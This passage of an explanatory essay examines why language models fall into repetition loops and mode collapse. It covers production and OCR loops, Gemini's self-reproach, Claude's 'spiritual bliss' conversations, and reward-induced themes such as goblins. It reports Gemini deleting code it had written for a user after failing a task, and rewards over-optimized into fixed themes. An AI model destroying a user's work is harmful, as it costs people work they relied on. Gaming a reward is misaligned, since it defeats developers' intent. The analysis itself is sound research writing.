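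EPIC's output followed the target entropy more closely than output from the standard decoding methods. An AI judge preferred EPIC's stories to those from a strong baseline in 58 percent of comparisons. EPIC also solved 85 percent of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 79 percent for greedy decoding. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 82 problems, in which case the difference would be five problems.

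The fitted weights matter more for the steering hypothesis. The largest weight Ahmed and Singh encountered was 0.2, and they report that the sign depends on the domain. A positive weight means the model gives too much probability to tokens that lead to uncertain text, as the rising entropy of base models suggests, while a negative weight means it gives too much to tokens that lead to predictable text, as steering would. However, overconfidence could also produce a negative weight, because EPIC's formula has no separate adjustment for it. Where the target text came from a larger model, the weight measures how the model differs from that larger model rather than from people.

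### What an average can hide

Average entropy can rise even when a minority of texts fall into loops. Suppose 5 percent of a model's texts end in loops with almost no entropy, while errors raise the entropy of the others from 2.5 to 3 nats per token. The average still rises from 2.5 to about 2.85 nats per token.

Cao and colleagues print a few passages that Qwen2.5-14B wrote at different levels of entropy. One of the three low-entropy passages is a numbered list of tropical storms, and another is an encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*. The entry has by far the lowest entropy, at 0.07 nats per token, and no phrase in it repeats endlessly. Cao and colleagues describe low-entropy text in general as either repetitive or copied word for word from the training data. A steering model might produce lists and memorized passages, but people write lists too, and Wikipedia has many. Three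 examples can't show whether the model produces such text more often than human writers do in the same places, which is the comparison that matters.

Measurements of average entropy are evidence against a strong tendency in base models to steer toward predictable text, but they can't rule out a weak one, because accumulated errors can hide it.

### A direct test

A more sensitive test would examine individual choices. At many points in human texts, a researcher would list the tokens the model considers plausible and estimate the future entropy after each one by sampling continuations. The researcher would then find the values of a and b for which probabilities proportional to

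p̂(token)^a × exp(−b × H(token))

best predict the tokens that people actually wrote. The exponent a absorbs general overconfidence or underconfidence, so b measures only the effect of future entropy. If b is zero, the model already gives predictable continuations the right probability. If b is positive, it gives them too little. If the model follows the steering formula exactly, a is 1 and b equals −β, because undoing the steering restores the human probabilities. In the earlier example with the new topic and the stock phrase, b would be −0.1.

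A negative b could still result from a general tendency to copy, so the researcher should add a term for tokens that copy earlier text and see whether b stays negative. The researcher should also check the future entropy estimates with a second, better model, since the first model's estimates reflect its own tendency to derail.

None of the researchers who proposed these corrections ran this test. The fits by Braverman and colleagues and by Ahmed and Singh come close, but they use lookaheads of only one and four tokens, and both groups aimed to improve the output. A longer lookahead takes a lot of computation but is feasible. With 10 candidate tokens, 20 continuations of each and 500 tokens per continuation, testing 5,000 positions would require generating 500 million tokens, which is manageable for a small model.

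Even this test would cover only contexts that people wrote, whereas loops begin in text that a model has already started to distort. Researchers could extend the test by stopping a model's text at various points, including just before a loop, and asking many people to write the next few words.

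## Loops observed in deployed systems and how they have been read

People who encounter a loop in a product usually see only the text, and they have explained such loops in three ways. The first explanation is that the decoding procedure or the context may have made the model repeat itself. The second is that post-training may have given the model a disposition toward some topic or persona, which a long output exaggerates. The third is that the model may prefer predictable text as such.

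Model providers mostly treat loops as a matter of settings. Google, for example, advises keeping Gemini 3 at a temperature of 1.0 to avoid loops. In tests on contest problems, reasoning models looped less at higher temperatures.

### Loops in routine work

Most loops in deployed systems are unremarkable. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that explains the program code behind financial transactions. The model writes out the business rules in the code, works out which methods (named blocks of code) call which others, and produces diagrams in PlantUML, a text format. In 75 to 80 percent of test runs, it got stuck on one of these jobs. It wrote similar conditions, repeated one method name or closed the same diagram over and over until it reached the length limit. Processing that normally took 28 minutes then took between 40 and 160 minutes.

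Wang and colleagues attribute the loops to greedy decoding combined with self-reinforcement. Replacing greedy decoding with a five-candidate beam search eliminated the loops, but only when the search stopped as soon as it had five finished candidates. If it continued searching for better ones, 60 percent of runs still looped. Wang and colleagues say stopping early works because it keeps the candidates diverse. A simpler explanation may be enough, since a looping text never finishes and so can't be one of the five.

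The model's probabilities were the same under both settings, so the stopping rule caused the difference in results. The probabilities may still have contributed to the loops. Wang and colleagues were wary of random sampling because they wanted the same output every time, and without a test at temperature 1, it is hard to say how often the model would have looped when sampling from its unmodified probabilities.

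Their other two remedies change the token probabilities. A presence penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, stopped loops of business rules but not loops of code or diagrams, perhaps because those have to reuse names and keywords. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced all three kinds. It used training pairs in which the rejected response contained 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies of a passage.

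Models that transcribe scanned pages loop too. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested many of them on 496 pages of Brazilian Portuguese, including handwritten and legal documents. They counted a page as a failure if the output reached the length limit and contained repeated passages. The table shows the failure rates of five models before further training, after training on transcriptions, and after DPO with looping outputs among the rejected examples.

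| Model | Original | Trained on transcriptions | With DPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

Cardoso and colleagues work for the company that developed two of the resulting models, and some of the differences are small. DPO reduced the Nanonets model's failures from eight of the 496 pages to one, or 0.20 percent. The larger differences are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek-OCR, a model built for this task, failed on 22 percent of the pages. Gemma 3 4B failed on 52 percent after Cardoso and colleagues trained it with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Training on transcriptions made Qwen2.5-VL-3B much more accurate, but its failures rose from 3 pages to 16.

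These loops give little reason to suspect a preference for predictable text. On a legible page, the next word is already nearly certain because the model can see it in the image, so a loop adds almost no predictability. Stopping at the bottom of the page would remove all remaining uncertainty. Training against examples of loops also removed most of them in four of these five models, which makes it hard to tell whether they reflected a preference or a bad habit.

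### Gemini's self-reproach

A loop is more likely to raise worries about a model's inner life when the repeated text is about the model than when it is a method name. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* reports that in June 2025 a user posted a screenshot in which Google's Gemini called itself a fool that nobody could trust any more. Gemini then deleted the code it had written.

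PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* describes a more extreme case from that summer. After failing to fix a programming bug, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family and its species, then to the planet, the universe, all possible and impossible universes, and eventually everything and nothing. It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

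Some users took this as distress. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* reproduces a June post by a user who was becoming concerned about "AI welfare". On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the behavior an "annoying infinite looping bug" and added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". TechRadar noted that he gave no details. Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders* reports that a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the news site Ars Technica that the company had made some updates while it worked on a permanent fix.

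Kilpatrick's explanation accounts for the form of the text fairly well. Each sentence repeats "I am a disgrace to" and names something larger, so the opening becomes easier to copy while the list of larger things runs out. The text then repeats exactly, much as the models tested by Ivgi and colleagues began repeating items when asked for more facts than they could produce. But the explanation doesn't show why Gemini was generating insults about itself in the first place, since a looping bug could just as well have produced 86 copies of an apology or a line of code.

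Screenshots can't settle that question, because people post the strange ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, one in 100,000 ends in a loop, and one loop in a hundred contains self-reproach. Of the 1,000 loops each day, users share some of the ten that sound like despair and ignore the rest, so people who read the news conclude that looping and despair go together. A screenshot also seldom includes the temperature or the whole conversation, and never shows what another model would have written.

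*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared several models in eight-turn conversations, including some that kept up pressure on the model, and rated the replies for frustration on a scale that runs to 10. More than 70 percent of conversations with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models, reached 5 or higher, compared with under 1 percent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. The 27-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemini Flash also spiraled into self-criticism, but its text stayed coherent.

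So the self-reproach occurs without an endless loop, and it is much more common in Google's models than in the others tested. This suggests that something in Google's training contributes to it, though the comparison doesn't show which stage. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) found the same theme in a calmer setting. When researchers asked Gemini about its past as a therapist would, it wrote about perfectionism, repeated apology and fear of replacement. Therapists' questions invite such answers, but no prompt had described Gemini as anxious or ashamed.

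An experiment in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) comes closer to separating a response to failure from a preference for predictable text. A system prompt told a Gemma model that it could issue a command to delete itself, and the model then received up to 20 neutral rejections in a row. It issued the command in some of these conversations but never in a control condition without rejections. Ending the conversation removes future entropy in both conditions, so if the model had issued the command only because it preferred predictable text, it should have done so in the control as well.

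### Conversations between two copies of Claude

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, reporting its tests of the new model. In one set of tests, researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In at least 90 percent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most had turned to cosmic unity, Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

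Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from different starting points, and says it did not intentionally train Claude to behave this way. The same pattern appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated safety tests, where Claude had a task, sometimes a harmful one. The researchers saw no other comparable state in those tests. Two assistants with no task may have little to discuss except being assistants, but that would not explain the pattern in these tests.

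When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but had not reached the spiritual stage. An early ending is consistent with the steering formula, but people also end conversations when they have nothing left to say. The comparison does show that the mantras and silences depended on a program that kept prompting the copies for another message after both had finished.

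Scott Alexander's blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten) explains the theme as a small bias that grows over a conversation. In his account, Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and the character that best fits this description is "kind of a hippie". The bias doesn't show in a single answer about flatworm genetics, but it accumulates when two copies of Claude build on each other's messages. Suppose a message has a 1 percent chance of being spiritual and every turn multiplies the odds by 1.2. The chance is 1.2 percent after one turn and about 70 percent after 30.

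Claude presumably has many slight biases, so the fact that this one wins needs explaining. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that the strongest bias must win eventually, even if it is only 1.001 times as strong as the next. That is true given enough time, but if the factor applies at every turn, the strongest bias is only 3 percent ahead after 30 turns and needs about 700 to become twice as prominent as its rival. Because Anthropic's conversations were so short and uniform, this bias must have been clearly stronger from the start, or the setup must have favored it.

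Alexander's analogy also shows how easy it is to misidentify the bias. When users had ChatGPT copy a picture of people hundreds of times, the copies drifted into caricatures of Black people, and he suspected a slight bias toward adding diversity. A reader then tried a picture of a tree, and the copies turned sepia and finally almost black, which suggests that part of the drift came from a tendency to darken colors. Amplification could explain both cases, even though his first guess about the bias was probably incomplete.

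In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish partly agree with Alexander. Bowman thinks Alexander's account is about right. Fish was surprised that one theme dominated so completely, and pointed out that the conversations move from philosophy to manic joy and then to calm and silence, whereas a bias that simply fed on itself should have made them ever more philosophical or ever more manic. The forced continuation may explain the last change, because silence normally follows a goodbye. Bowman also warned against reading much into differences between Claude versions, because the versions differ in pretraining data and in several parts of their fine-tuning.

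A preference for predictability explains the silent ending, but little of what precedes it. Multiplication tables would be as predictable as mantras, and the two copies could have fallen silent on the second turn, but they produced pages of florid, fairly varied prose. Measuring the entropy of each message would show whether predictability rises from the beginning or only once the copies have run out of new content.

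### Where other models settle

Informal experiments in 2026 extended the comparison to other companies' models. A researcher let two copies of each model talk for 30 turns, with the same short system prompt and five different openings. Many of the conversations ended with the two copies saying goodbye over and over. Before the farewells, the conversations differed by model. xAI's Grok drifted into grandiose, incoherent text, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and kept revising them.

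Even when the researcher asked two copies of GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, they ended up drafting a reply to someone who argues about the difficulty grades of different gyms. They polished it until they were sending the same two short lines back and forth. This looks like an ordinary repetition loop, and each copy had the other's identical message in its context.

The researcher then forbade GPT-5.2 to design systems, use version numbers or build decision trees. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 it had become a branching decision procedure. GPT-5.2 had returned to the forbidden theme in a new form, as we would expect if it had a disposition toward that theme. A model that steers toward predictable text should have switched to another predictable kind of text instead. The test is loose because an instruction is weaker than a ban enforced by the decoding program. When the researcher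 combined the same rules with the topic of climbing, all three runs stayed on climbing, though in great technical detail.

The Allen Institute for AI also releases versions of its OLMo model saved during training, so changes in the loops can be followed from stage to stage. Early in instruction tuning, the copies recited stock offers of help with ever longer chains of postscripts. At step 6,000, all five conversations repeated the same exchanges word for word. After preference alignment, the conversations covered programming tutorials and fantasy stories, and early in reinforcement learning they covered physics and gene editing. By step 2,300 of that stage, four of the five had shrunk to short meditative phrases such as "I listen. I wait. I am."

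No single theme dominated the finished OLMo models' conversations, but some still ended in rounds of reworded farewells. The researcher had wondered whether long self-conversations push models so far from their training data that they revert to base-model behavior. The OLMo results don't settle this, but they show that post-training changes both how a conversation gets stuck and what it gets stuck on. Each version had five conversations, so the exact order of events could be partly due to chance.

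### The same answer to every question

An older case from OpenAI shows how readily people infer a training method from strange behavior. In 2022, a researcher noticed that the company's model text-davinci-002, sampled at temperature 1, gave almost the same answer every time to "Are bugs real?", namely that there is no one answer. The model often gave each successive token a probability above 99 percent. The older base model davinci, when asked for a random number up to 100, spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The newer model had a much stronger favorite, usually 97, 33 or 42, depending on the wording.

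The researcher called this mode collapse, meaning that the model had narrowed its output to a few options. Unlike in a repetition loop, the repetition occurs across separate answers, but two of the tests are relevant to loops. In the first, raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became gibberish before it became varied, so a lower effective temperature doesn't fully explain the narrowing. In the second, when the researcher inserted new sentences into the middle of an answer, the model incorporated them and usually returned to the same conclusion, that everyone must decide for themselves whether bugs are real.

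The researcher thought this resembled the behavior of an agent with a goal. A model that steers its output should return to the same place after a disturbance. But text-davinci-002 returned to one particular answer, and a strongly learned template would also produce that behavior. Many other answers would satisfy a general preference for predictable text.

The report originally attributed the behavior to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of responses supply the reward. Dozens of people discussed the findings over several months without questioning this, because the behavior seemed to fit reinforcement learning so well. Then several sources told the researcher that OpenAI had probably not trained the model that way, but had used a "similar but slightly different" method with the same human feedback data. The mistake matters for the steering hypothesis because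 reinforcement learning, unlike training on fixed text, can reward steering. The comparison with davinci was also doubtful, since text-davinci-002 had probably started from a different base model.

### Themes that came from rewards

In some cases developers have known what they rewarded. According to an anecdote from OpenAI, researchers once trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it continued led to a wedding party. The transitions usually made sense, but at least once the model broke off the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Weddings were what the reward scored as most positive, although reaching the same outcome by different routes looks like steering.

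OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* gives a better documented example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent after GPT-5.1's release in November 2025. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors.

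In this case, a theme spread through a model's output without any loop. Steering toward predictable text would not favor mentions of goblins, since few readers expect them in an answer about software. OpenAI found the cause because it could count the words across versions and look up what it had rewarded. People outside the companies who try to explain Gemini's self-reproach or Claude's mantras have to work mostly from the text.
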